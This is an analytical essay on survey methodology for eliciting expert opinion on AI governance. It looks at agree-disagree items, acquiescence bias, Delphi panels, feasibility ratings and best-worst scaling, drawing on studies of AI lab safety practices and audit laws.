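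Omissions can do more harm when respondents have to pick from a list. If the audit law is the only binding measure listed, people who would rather make developers liable for damage will choose it as the closest option, and it would lose some of that support if liability were added. Most of the multiple-choice policy questions in the CFR questionnaire include an "other" option to prevent this. A compulsory question about how AI might open new paths of development for poorer countries does not, so an expert who expects something outside the four listed mechanisms still has to choose one of them.

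An open response field lets experts suggest options the researchers did not think of. The experts in the thresholds survey mildly agreed that there should be further types of threshold. Participants in the open consultation suggested specific ones, such as how a system is deployed and how many users it reaches (14 participants), how autonomously it acts (11) and its economic impact (5). These counts are not comparable with ratings, because a person who didn't mention autonomy may still think it important.

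Ojanen and colleagues included a comment field with every item. When they offered seven measures against the concentration of power in the AI industry, respondents suggested others, including strict standards like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, which are close to the audit law. The questionnaire ended with an open question about policy responses it had not covered enough. Since this was the final round, the other experts could not rate the suggestions. An open question in the first round would have left time for everyone to rate the best suggestions in the second.

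## What does agreement with a policy statement show?

The quickest way to collect opinions on a long list of policy options is to turn each one into a statement and have people rate it from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Survey researchers call this an agree-disagree item. The same scale fits any statement, so respondents can rate dozens of policies in a few minutes.

### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

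The leading early example in AI policy is the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues on what AGI labs should do. They invited 92 specialists in AGI safety and governance, and about half of the 51 who responded worked at AGI labs. Of the 50 statements, 30 were compulsory. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50. The researchers scored the answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree".

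Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and the mean score across all 50 statements was 1.39. Seven practices reached 98% agreement, including third-party audits, risk assessments before deployment, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. The most opposed statement, that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, drew disagreement from only 16.2% of respondents.

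Lab staff agreed more on average (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), although no single statement showed a significant difference. Schuett and colleagues report that the gap between lab staff and academics is highly significant, but their test compared individual ratings, so it counted a person who rated 45 statements as 45 independent observations. Someone who agrees readily raises the average on every statement, so a few such people among the 25 lab respondents could account for much of the gap.

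Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. They see this as an advantage because they wanted to find ideas with broad support that others could then make concrete. They also did not specify when labs should adopt each practice, so one respondent may have been thinking of next year and another of the period just before AGI. They probably missed some leading experts and favoured people they already knew when choosing their sample. They suggest that later surveys include specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety.

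In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) present two evaluations of the paper that they organised for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. Both rated the paper highly. The first evaluator worried that the sample over-represented people who already favoured strict safety norms, and asked whether they would still support audits or red teaming that significantly delayed a product. The second pointed out that some statements came from the labs' own practices and plans, so lab staff were partly approving what their employers already did. The evaluators also questioned the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. The ratings alone don't support that conclusion, because agreement that a lab should have a chief risk officer doesn't show whether it has one. Schuett and colleagues had to rely on public information for that.

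### What became of the endorsed practices

Some of the practices are now law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the 2023 survey, the statement that labs should report safety incidents had a mean of 1.7.

Third-party audits took longer, with more than three and a half years passing between the 98% agreement and labs' commitment to hire external auditors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to early June, found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes still lacked genuinely independent audits. OpenAI later supported a proposal to make such audits compulsory (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In December, *White House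 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that labs had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

Companies have moved away from another endorsed practice. The statement that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities had a mean of 1.6. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments of this kind by July 2026. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who took part in the 2023 survey, makes a similar complaint in the index about commitments to release systems only with adequate safety measures.

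None of this shows that the respondents were insincere. They were answering for themselves about what labs should do, not predicting what labs would do. At a workshop held alongside the survey, participants warned that a lab might give up profit for safety only if other labs did the same. An expert can therefore believe that all labs should pause together but that no lab should pause alone. These views lead to different policies, but the statement "AGI labs should pause" doesn't distinguish between them.

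Agreement on audits also left open what auditors should do. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler (a co-author of the 2023 survey) and colleagues were still working towards rigorous third-party assessment in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Why 98% can tell you so little

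How much should a legislator learn from hearing that most experts agree with a practice? That depends on how often experts would also agree with a useless one. Suppose the legislator starts by giving the practice an even chance of being worthwhile. If 98% of worthwhile practices and 90% of worthless ones would win a majority, then news of a majority raises the probability from 50% to

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

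A majority of respondents to the 2023 survey agreed with 49 of the 50 statements (98%), but nobody knows what share of worthless practices would also get majority agreement. The researchers took the statements from labs' practices and plans, the literature and discussions with experts, so bad ideas were unlikely to be included. A few deliberately doubtful statements would have given readers something to compare the 98% with.

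Some of the wording also made disagreement almost impossible. Respondents gave a mean score of 1.8 to the statement that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions". Statements that named particular ways of restricting access scored lower, with 1.3 for releasing models in stages and 1.2 for providing them only through an interface that the lab controls. Schuett and colleagues suspect that even these statements were too general, since the right strategy depends on the circumstances. The word "appropriate" allows each respondent to imagine the right circumstances and agree. The same is true of "adequate" measures against espionage and "sufficiently" dangerous capabilities.

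Respondents can also agree with a statement without giving anything up. A lab with a limited budget might have to choose between a larger red team and better protection against spies, but a respondent can strongly agree with both, and with the other 48 statements.

The result is a ceiling effect, in which ratings bunch so close to the top of the scale that they no longer separate the options. An expert who thinks audits would prevent ten times as much harm as red teaming can only tick "strongly agree" for both. The five highest-rated practices all had means between 1.76 and 1.9, out of a maximum of 2, so their order is very weak evidence of which is most valuable. With 51 respondents, 98% agreement means that one person did not agree. Even if the panel had been a random sample of all experts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90% to almost 100%.

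A different scale can spread the answers out. *Tipping scales* (Schrage, 2021) describes an experiment by Timbrook, Smyth and Olson with 1,002 returned questionnaires. About half used an agree-disagree scale, and the rest asked how well each statement described the respondent, from "not at all" to "completely". For half of the positive statements, such as "I consider myself a leader", the second scale produced lower averages and more varied answers. However, it forces everyone with a negative view to choose "not at all", which would matter little for a list of practices that hardly anyone opposes.

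### Agreeing out of habit

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which is called acquiescence. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) gives three explanations, each with some evidence. Some respondents agree because they are polite and dislike friction. Others assume the researcher believes the statement and defer to the researcher's apparent expertise. A third group takes shortcuts and tends to agree because people find it easier to think of reasons for a claim than against it.

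The format also gives respondents extra work. If the statement is "Independent audits are a very effective way to prevent severe harm", a person who thinks audits are fairly effective has to decide whether that is close enough to "very effective" to agree, and two people with the same opinion may decide differently. Changing "very" to "fairly" makes things worse, because people who think audits are useless and people who think they are extremely effective will both disagree.

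An item-specific scale avoids this by using answer options that name the quality being measured, as in "How effective would independent audits be at preventing severe harm: not at all, slightly, fairly, very or extremely effective?"

Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, a large survey of the general public. Interviewers first asked everyone about three related opinions in one format. About an hour later, randomly chosen subgroups answered about the same opinions in other formats. The correlations between all these answers allow researchers to estimate how much of the variation comes from opinions and how much from the format. With every variable except the random error *e* standardised, the model is

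*Y* = *hT* + *e*  and  *T* = *vF* + *mM*.

*Y* is the recorded answer, *T* is its stable part, *F* is the person's opinion, and *M* is how the person responds to that format. An item's quality is *h*²*v*², the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion.

| Subject | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree-disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two items) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
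| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Whom the country should admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

For the job questions, the comparison scale ran from "not at all true" to "very true", which is close to agree-disagree. Adding answer options didn't improve the agree-disagree items on the effects of immigration, which did best with five options and worse with seven or eleven.

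These errors can even reverse a finding. In the model, the correlation between two agree-disagree items is the true correlation times their quality, plus a term *h*²*m*² for the shared format (assuming both items have the same coefficients). With *h*² = 0.8, *v*² = 0.6 and *m*² = 0.4, which is roughly what the admission questions showed, the quality is 0.48 and the extra term is 0.32. Suppose that experts who favour the audit law tend to reject the claim that companies can regulate themselves, with a true correlation of −0.4. The survey would then show

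0.48 × (−0.4) + 0.32 ≈ +0.13.

A reader of the results would conclude that supporters of the law trust companies slightly more than its opponents do. Such reversals occur in practice. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) covers 160 tests on political and psychological attitudes and finds that acquiescence can badly distort the relationships between these attitudes and sometimes reverses their sign.

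Reversing half of the statements is a common remedy, but Saris and colleagues advise against relying on it. People make more mistakes when they have to disagree with a negative statement. Someone who agrees with both a statement and its opposite also ends up in the middle of the scale, only because the two answers cancel out.

The evidence on agree-disagree items is more mixed than these four experiments suggest. In the experiment on whom to admit, the agree-disagree version was about admitting "more" people, while the item-specific version offered "many", "some", "a few" or "none", so the content changed along with the format. The item-specific question on whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients had a quality of only 0.21, and one agree-disagree version did better. Saris and colleagues think that respondents didn't know the answer. No response format can supply missing knowledge,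 and questions about laws that nobody has tried may have the same problem.

*Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 20 experiments. Three studies found item-specific questions more valid, none found agree-disagree questions more valid, and six found no consistent difference. Five found item-specific questions more reliable, two found agree-disagree questions more reliable, and two found no difference. One of the two that favoured agree-disagree questions was a small experiment with 64 people, *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019). It found the agree-disagree scale more reliable but no more valid. Reliability measures only consistency, and a person who agrees with every statement is very consistent. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) found little evidence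 that rewriting the answer options improves data. On balance, item-specific questions are the better default, but not every survey is likely to gain as much from them as the European ones did.

### Are experts any different?

All of this evidence comes from the general public, and experts may well acquiesce less. The review by Dykema and colleagues links acquiescence particularly to lower levels of education, but *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* found that education made no difference on a good-quality panel in experiments with true-or-false claims about politics. On a low-quality online panel, people who reported postgraduate degrees seemed to acquiesce the most, but careless and fraudulent respondents caused that result. Acquiescence bias was about 5 percentage points on the better panel, compared with 12 on the poor one.

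Invited experts are unlikely to be frauds, and in the 2023 results they did not agree with everything. For the statement that labs should notify one another before deployment, 29% chose the neutral option and 16% said they didn't know. But there are also reasons to expect some acquiescence, since experts often know the researchers, can guess what the researchers favour, and are busy, and thirteen seconds is little time to consider whether labs should register large training runs with a government.

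Acquiescence can't explain the consensus on audits. Agreement would still be 83% after subtracting 15 points, the largest average effect in those political experiments. Acquiescence could matter more for statements with middling support, and for the difference between lab staff and academics.

Researchers could measure acquiescence directly by reversing a random half of the statements for each expert, such as "Labs may deploy powerful models without a third-party audit". With 51 people, a single pair of statements would give too imprecise an estimate to reveal a 5-point effect. If the estimate were averaged over 50 pairs, the margin of error would be around 3 points if all ratings were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because each person gives many ratings. That would probably be enough to show whether experts acquiesce as much as the public, though they would make more mistakes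 on the reversed statements.

### Eighty percent of what?

"80% agree" can mean that four-fifths of a panel agrees, that one person agrees fairly strongly, or that one person thinks the statement has an 80% chance of being true. Suppose everyone on a panel thinks there is a 60% chance that an audit law would do more good than harm, and so ticks "somewhat agree". The result is 100% agreement with a claim that each member considers only 60% likely.

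Support can also be stronger when the probability of being right is lower. One expert is 95% sure that the law would do a little good, worth 1 unit, and sees a 5% chance that it would do equally little harm. Another sees a 60% chance of a benefit worth 10 units and a 40% chance of an equally large harm. The expected benefit is 0.9 units for the first and 2 for the second, so the second has more reason to support the law despite being much less sure that it would help. It is unclear which of them should "strongly agree" because, as Saris and colleagues note, some people take "strongly" to mean an extreme position and others take it to mean certainty.

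CaML, which runs polls about AI alignment on an online forum, tried to settle what agreement means by instructing respondents that "% agree is your % credence in a given position". Credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The instruction removes one ambiguity and works well for predictions. It works less well for statements about, for example, where the next dollar is best spent, because the answer depends partly on a person's values.

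It also can't help if the claim is unclear. One forum member declined to answer because a probability for "Benchmarks will become useless" could be anything from very low to very high, depending on how many benchmarks were meant and how useless they had to be. They recommended clarifying each question until a forecasting site could publish it. Another participant changed an answer considerably after learning from a comment what the question meant. CaML replied that more clarification might make the polls less accessible.

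If a survey asks both how desirable the audit law is and how likely it is to reduce severe incidents, the survey report should label percentages for the first question as shares of respondents and percentages for the second as probabilities.

### Where the format earns its place

Agree-disagree items are still useful for sorting a long list. Item-specific questions usually take longer to answer, because the options change from one question to the next. In eleven minutes, the 2023 panel identified the practices that met resistance, which are the most useful results for deciding what to study next. Audits had a mean of 1.8, while telling a government before deployment had a mean of 0.9, with lab staff averaging 0.5 and academics 1.5. The difference between lab staff and academics wasn't statistically significant, but it would be a sensible subject for interviews.

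The common scale makes such comparisons between groups easy, provided that the groups use it in the same way, and its results are easy to understand. Of the 51 respondents, 33 agreed to be named, including staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though none spoke for an employer. In 2023, a legislator could have cited this panel to counter a claim that experts were divided over whether labs should have their models audited at all, but not to show that experts supported a particular audit law.

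A published set of ratings also gives later researchers a baseline. Anyone repeating the survey should keep the original statements and scale, even if better ones are available, and put new questions after them. Otherwise, if support for pausing had fallen since 2023, nobody could tell whether experts had changed their minds or were reacting to the new wording.

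## What is gained by rating desirability, effectiveness and feasibility separately?

On an agree-disagree scale, an engineer who thinks audits don't work and a political scientist who thinks no parliament will require them can both disagree with a proposal to require audits. With a separate scale for each judgement, the engineer rates effectiveness low and the political scientist rates feasibility low. In 1970 the American information scientist Murray Turoff built the Policy Delphi, a survey method, on this idea. Its respondents rate each policy option on several scales, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and rate again.

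Turoff used four scales: desirability, feasibility, importance and confidence. Each had four points and no neutral middle, although respondents could decline to judge. Turoff defined the points. A "very desirable" option was worth adopting on its own merits, while a "desirable" one was worth adopting alongside other measures. "Definitely feasible" meant the option needed no further research, faced no political obstacle and was acceptable to the public. Effectiveness had no scale of its own, so beliefs about whether an option would work went into the desirability rating.

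Turoff assumed that a decision-maker wants to see the options and the strongest case for and against each, and doesn't need a verdict from the group. Ojanen and colleagues describe a Policy Delphi as a way to map the disagreements about an issue and the assumptions behind them.

### What happens between the rounds

The rounds come from the original Delphi method, which RAND, an American research institute, developed for military forecasting. Its premise, according to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, is that asking the same anonymous experts the same questions several times, and sharing the answers, helps a group to reach a consensus that can serve as evidence. For the audit law, the process might go like this:

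1. Twenty experts rate the law alone and write down their reasons. Fourteen call it infeasible.
2. A facilitator counts the ratings, removes the names and groups the reasons. Nine of the fourteen doubt that Congress would pass the law, and five think there are too few auditors.
3. Each expert receives the distribution of ratings, a reminder of their own, and the reasons on both sides. One replies that security firms already employ people who could do the audits.
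4. Everyone rates the law again. Those who worried about the supply of auditors may change their answers, while those who worried about Congress have no new reason to.

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) explains that the rounds ideally continue until the answers are fairly stable. McKiernan (2007) puts the usual limit at three rounds, after which participants run out of new ideas and get bored. Many studies also skip the written reasons and collect a single number from each person. That saves time, but the experts learn only where the majority stands, and the five who worried about auditors would never read the reply.

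The facilitator has a good deal of influence, because an argument they judge irrelevant never reaches the panel. Whether a study succeeds also depends on its aim. If the experts are still split ten to ten after three rounds, a researcher who wanted consensus has failed, but Turoff would have been satisfied as long as the reasons for the split were clear. *The Delphi Technique* identifies two assumptions behind the method, that several minds are better than one and that experts' reasoned views are better than guesses, and neither requires the experts to agree.

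### What a European panel wanted and what it expected

Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists in digital and AI policy to a two-round Policy Delphi in 2024. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so the panel had 29 members in all. Nearly all were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profit organisations. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

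In the first round, the experts rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for likelihood and once for desirability. The averages were:

| Statement (shortened) | Likelihood | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Public infrastructure and open systems are central to the EU's success | 3.09 | 3.95 |
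| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Safety concerns severely restrict larger models | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU rules drive innovation and companies abroad | 2.64 | 1.86 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the columns a "desirability-probability gap" and conclude that the experts thought the policies they most wanted were the least likely. The averages support a weaker claim, that these experts did not expect things merely because they wanted them. The two most desired developments do have likelihood ratings just below the midpoint. But of the six developments the experts wanted on balance, they rated a severe restriction of larger models both least likely and least desirable. They rated a powerful AI Office the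 most likely of the six, and it was among the more desired.

The size of the gap between the desirability and likelihood ratings means little, because a 4 on one scale measures something different from a 4 on the other. The midpoint of the likelihood scale was labelled "neutral", which could mean an even chance or no opinion. For global governance, 36% of the experts chose this midpoint.

Ojanen and colleagues also describe the desired policies as less *feasible*, but respondents rated how likely they were. Several European countries have held citizens' assemblies, so low expectations of citizen panels at EU level probably reflect doubts about political will more than doubts about whether the panels could work. A campaigner would respond to doubts about political will by lobbying, and to doubts about practicality by designing a workable panel.

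The study also omits the step that distinguishes a Delphi study from an ordinary survey, because nobody revised a rating. In the second round, the experts saw only general findings from the first and answered new questions about policy options, with no ranking items because respondents had struggled with them. Group pressure therefore can't have produced the gap, but nobody knows whether exchanging arguments would have narrowed it.

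Likelihood ratings can be checked against later events. Ojanen and colleagues note that, as the experts expected, larger models have so far faced no concrete restrictions on safety grounds.

### Measures that almost everyone called feasible

In a larger international survey, published in December 2024, 76 experts judged the effectiveness and technical feasibility of 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. The researchers chose the experts for their influential publications, leadership of professional organisations or participation in major AI conferences, and tried to include a range of countries and institutions.

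At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. This is the ceiling effect again, and it makes the feasibility scale almost useless for choosing between measures. The high ratings do suggest that technical obstacles are not holding most of the measures back.

The effectiveness ratings were more informative because experts gave them separately for different kinds of risk. Experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information highest, with 70% to 91% calling them effective, depending on the risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62% to 87% for third-party audits before deployment. A single question about whether audits are effective would not have shown this difference of 25 percentage points between risks.

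### A US panel that became more doubtful

RAND's study by Romanosky and colleagues is closer to a conventional Delphi. Its 24 US experts took part in three rounds in January and February 2025. The 11 categories of measures were meant to give people incentives to make an AI-caused catastrophe less likely.

The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. By the last round, they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories.

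That change may reflect deliberation, with the experts learning about obstacles from one another, but only if the same people took part at the beginning and the end. Romanosky and colleagues report 24 experts, but a summary of their study on the website ThinkTankWeekly gives 16. The smaller figure may be a mistake, or it may be the number who completed the final round. If eight people did leave, the average could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose all 24 gave an average feasibility rating of 3.0 in the first round, and the eight who left had averaged 3.6. The other 16 must have averaged 2.7 from the start, so the average would fall by 0.3 once the eight left. A report on a Delphi study should therefore give the number of respondents in every round, and calculate changes only from people who answered both times.

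Events may also have changed the ratings. The new US president rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, so an expert who was still hopeful about federal rules early that month might have been less hopeful in February, even without reading the panel's comments.

### Why do the results on audits differ?

Experts seem to have given three different verdicts on audits in less than two years.

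| Study | What the experts judged | Result for audits |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Whether AGI labs should have third-party audits | 98% agreed |
| International survey, published December 2024 | Whether audits before deployment are effective and technically feasible | 62% to 87% effective, at least 91% feasible |
| Romanosky and colleagues, early 2025 | Whether mandatory audits are desirable and feasible | Among the least promising of 11 categories |

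Part of the difference must come from the questions. Support is 11 to 36 points lower when respondents are asked whether a measure is effective against a particular risk than when they are asked whether labs should adopt it, though different people answered the two questions. This makes sense, because someone can easily agree that a lab should commission an audit while thinking the audit will probably miss the danger. RAND's experts also had to consider whether a measure was feasible, but if that were their only objection, they would have rated mandatory audits as clearly desirable. RAND's own list of findings describes most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. ThinkTankWeekly's summary says the experts found nearly all the categories desirable, but RAND's list is the better authority.

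Whether a company acts voluntarily or a government forces it to seems to matter even more. The best evidence comes from RAND's results, where voluntary safety standards were among the most promising categories and mandatory ones among the least. The same experts judged both in the same weeks and on the same scales, so neither the panel nor the date can explain the contrast. The 2023 respondents showed a milder version of this pattern and were much keener on audits than on notifying a government before deployment. The difference is partly because a voluntary standard doesn't need a vote in Congress.

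The choice of experts may also matter. The 272 experts in MIT's study concluded in late 2025 that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement, and 80% of Ojanen and colleagues' respondents opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Both panels were more international than RAND's. But they judged what was needed, while RAND's experts also judged what could be done in the United States, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the panel. The large share of lab staff in the 2023 survey is an unlikely explanation, since the academics also agreed with most of the statements.

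Experts are unlikely to have lost faith in audits between 2023 and 2025, because most respondents to the international survey, which appeared only weeks before RAND's study began, considered audits effective. Judgements of feasibility depend more on when experts are asked. The California and New York laws on frontier AI took effect in 2026, according to Koonin (2026). OpenAI has since backed compulsory audits, and labs have voluntarily agreed to hire external auditors. The state laws and the labs' agreement fit RAND's conclusion that progress would come from the states and from industry, but OpenAI's support for compulsory audits is a reason to ask the feasibility question again.

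The word "audit" may also have meant different things to different respondents. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for frontier AI auditing, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. An expert could easily want the lowest level everywhere and think the highest level infeasible.

Compulsion and political prospects together probably explain most of the gap, and nothing in the three results suggests that experts consider audits useless. A researcher could check this by asking one panel to rate both "AI companies should commission audits" and "Congress should require audits" for desirability, effectiveness and feasibility, using the same definition of an audit. If every rating were high except the feasibility of the second version, a legislator would know that the experts saw Congress as the obstacle.

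### How separate are the ratings?

Someone who likes a policy may rate it highly on every scale, so that three scales provide little more information than one. The European averages are evidence against an extreme version of this problem, because the experts rated the statement that governments would fall behind as both the most likely and the least desirable. Averages can still hide individuals whose hopes influence their predictions. However, some overlap between desirability and effectiveness is legitimate.

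One remedy is to have respondents rate every option for effectiveness before they see the desirability scale. Another is to make the desirability question conditional: "If the audit law halved the number of severe incidents, how desirable would it be?" The answer then depends on costs and values rather than on whether the respondent thinks audits work.

A researcher can measure how much rating one scale affects ratings on another by randomly assigning half the panel to rate effectiveness first and the other half desirability first, then comparing the effectiveness ratings. With 24 experts and a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.8 points, so detecting anything but a very large effect would require a bigger survey.

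### Feasible for whom, and when?

Studies define feasibility differently, and a law can be feasible by some definitions but not by others. Turoff's definition of "definitely feasible" combined research, politics and public acceptance. The international survey covered only technical feasibility, and Ojanen and colleagues measured likelihood. In health research, feasibility can mean the combined effect of everything that influences whether a particular health system manages to introduce a treatment.

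A recent American proposal shows how these ratings can differ. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework built around mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The framework does not define terms such as "severe risk". The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. These gaps may make the framework easier to pass, but they also make it harder to enforce and probably less effective. An expert who gives it 3 out of 5 for feasibility could be averaging a good chance of passage in Congress with a poor chance of enforcement.

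Passing a law leaves much undecided in other places too. A year after California passed its frontier AI law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements it matters for AI governance across the United States and the world.

Researchers can ask separately whether an option is technically possible, legally sound, administratively manageable and politically achievable, specifying the government and year in question. For RAND's 11 categories, this would raise the number of ratings per round from 33 to 66, assuming one scale each for desirability and effectiveness. A shorter alternative is a single feasibility rating followed by "What is the main obstacle?" The answer is often more useful than separate ratings because it can identify something policymakers can change. Twelve of the 18 experts who answered Ojanen and colleagues' question about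 keeping EU rules adaptable said it was very important to have enough resources for enforcement, which a legislator can fund in the next budget.

### Can a low rating become a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Political feasibility is unusual because a low rating can be self-fulfilling. If legislators read that experts consider mandatory audits politically infeasible, they may not propose any. A low rating for technical feasibility, by contrast, doesn't make an audit any harder to carry out.

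Combining the ratings into one score hides a policy's feasibility, which the people best placed to use the survey can often change. Suppose an audit law has a 5% chance of passing and would prevent 40% of severe incidents, while a voluntary standard has an 80% chance of adoption and would prevent 5%. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected reduction of 2% for the law and 4% for the standard, so the standard looks better to someone who can't influence either policy's chances. But if a senator's support would raise the law's chance of passing to 25%, the law's expected reduction becomes 10%.

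Feasibility is still worth rating, because legislators have limited time and RAND's advice to concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government is useful to a state official or a company. It is better to publish the ratings separately, with their date and the reasons for them, and to ask experts what would make an infeasible option feasible. From an answer such as "a serious accident" or "support from two large developers", readers can also tell when the rating is out of date.

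### Learning or giving in?

When ratings move closer together over several rounds, the experts may have learned something, or those in the minority may have tired of disagreeing. Anonymity helps because nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in person, but everyone can still see what the majority thinks.

Researchers who ran early experiments with Delphi found signs of both learning and conformity. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. How far people moved depended on their distance from the group's median and also on their distance from the true answer. A simple model of this is

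change = *a*(*M* − *x*) + *b*(*T* − *x*),

where *x* is a person's first answer, *M* is the group's median and *T* is the true answer. The number *a* measures the pull of the group and *b* the pull of the truth. When the researchers know *T*, they can estimate both. With a question about whether Congress will pass an audit law by 2030, they have to wait to find out *T*. With desirability there may be no *T* at all, so a change of rating can't show whether a person has learned anything.

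This limits what anyone can conclude from the growing scepticism of RAND's experts. An average can fall through conformity alone. If three experts rate an option's feasibility at 2 and two rate it at 5, the median is 2 and the average is 3.2. If the two optimists then give in and answer 3, the average falls to 2.4, although nobody has offered an argument and the median is still 2. A fall in the median would be harder to explain by conformity, because the centre of opinion would have moved too.

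Experts' written reasons are the best evidence available of why they changed their ratings. An expert who lowers a rating and writes "I hadn't realised that the agency has twelve staff" has learned something, while one who writes "I'll go with the group" is deferring to the others. Researchers can also show half of a panel only the ratings and the other half the ratings with reasons. If both halves converge equally, the reasons probably contributed little. To measure how much of the change came from news between rounds, researchers can have a third group answer again without seeing any feedback.

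## What happens when experts must choose between options?

An expert who rates policy options one at a time can approve of all of them, which is little help to a legislature with time for only one AI bill this year. Researchers learn more about experts' priorities from questions where favouring one option means giving up another.

### Ranking the whole list

The simplest way to make experts choose between options is to have them rank the options from first to last. The researcher adds up each option's ranks, and the option with the lowest total comes first. Ojanen and colleagues did this in the first round of their Policy Delphi, leaving out incomplete answers. Some of their experts considered many of the options equal, and in the second round the researchers asked for ratings of importance instead.

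A strict ranking doesn't allow ties, so an expert who thinks four measures are equally important has to invent an order. If 20 such experts ordered the measures at random, the best and worst average ranks would typically differ by about 0.6 places, and a reader could easily mistake that gap for a preference. Researchers can avoid this by allowing ties.

*Chinese Consumers' Preferences for Attributes of Fresh Milk* notes that ranking is easy with a few items but can become exhausting as the number grows. A full ranking of *n* options settles *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 45 for ten options and 1,378 for 53.

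### Picking the best and the worst

In best-worst scaling, respondents see a few options at a time and pick only the best and the worst of each set. *Divergent beliefs about food safety and affordability in Nigeria*, which applies the method to policy options, gives three reasons for preferring it to rating or ranking. Respondents can't call everything "very important", they don't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means, and they pick extremes more easily and consistently than they rank four or more options.

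The usual score, which *What Do Dads Want in a Parenting Program* applies to parenting courses, is

(times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose ten experts compare the audit law with security standards, stricter liability and more research funding. These four options form four possible sets of three, and each option is in three of them. Every expert answers all four sets, so each option appears 30 times in total.

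| Policy option | Times best | Times worst | Times shown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards | 16 | 4 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Audit law | 14 | 8 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Stricter liability | 6 | 12 | 30 | −0.20 |
| Research money | 4 | 16 | 30 | −0.40 |

The audit law has many supporters and many opponents, but an option chosen as best in six answers and as worst in none would get the same score of 0.20. Researchers should therefore publish the best and worst counts along with the scores.

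When all options appear equally often, the scores add up to zero. They would look the same whether the experts thought all four measures were excellent or all four harmful. Adding "no new policy" as a fifth option lets readers see which measures the experts prefer to doing nothing.

Experts in other fields have used the method. *Developing the Iranian health insurance benefit optimization model* describes 163 health-system experts using it to weigh criteria for funding health technologies. In *Policy options to transform food systems for affordable and healthy diets*, stakeholders in South Africa used it to set priorities among food policies.

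### Dividing points or money

Experts can also divide 100 points between the options, and the researcher then averages the points each option receives. The averages show how far apart the options are, provided everyone knows what a point represents. If points measure importance, an expert who gives audits 60 points and liability 20 considers audits three times as important. If the points represent shares of the next million dollars of spending, an expert should put all 100 on the best use of the money, unless its returns would fall before the million was spent. When the options are laws, the scarce resource is often a legislature's time, so the question could ask experts to divide that instead.

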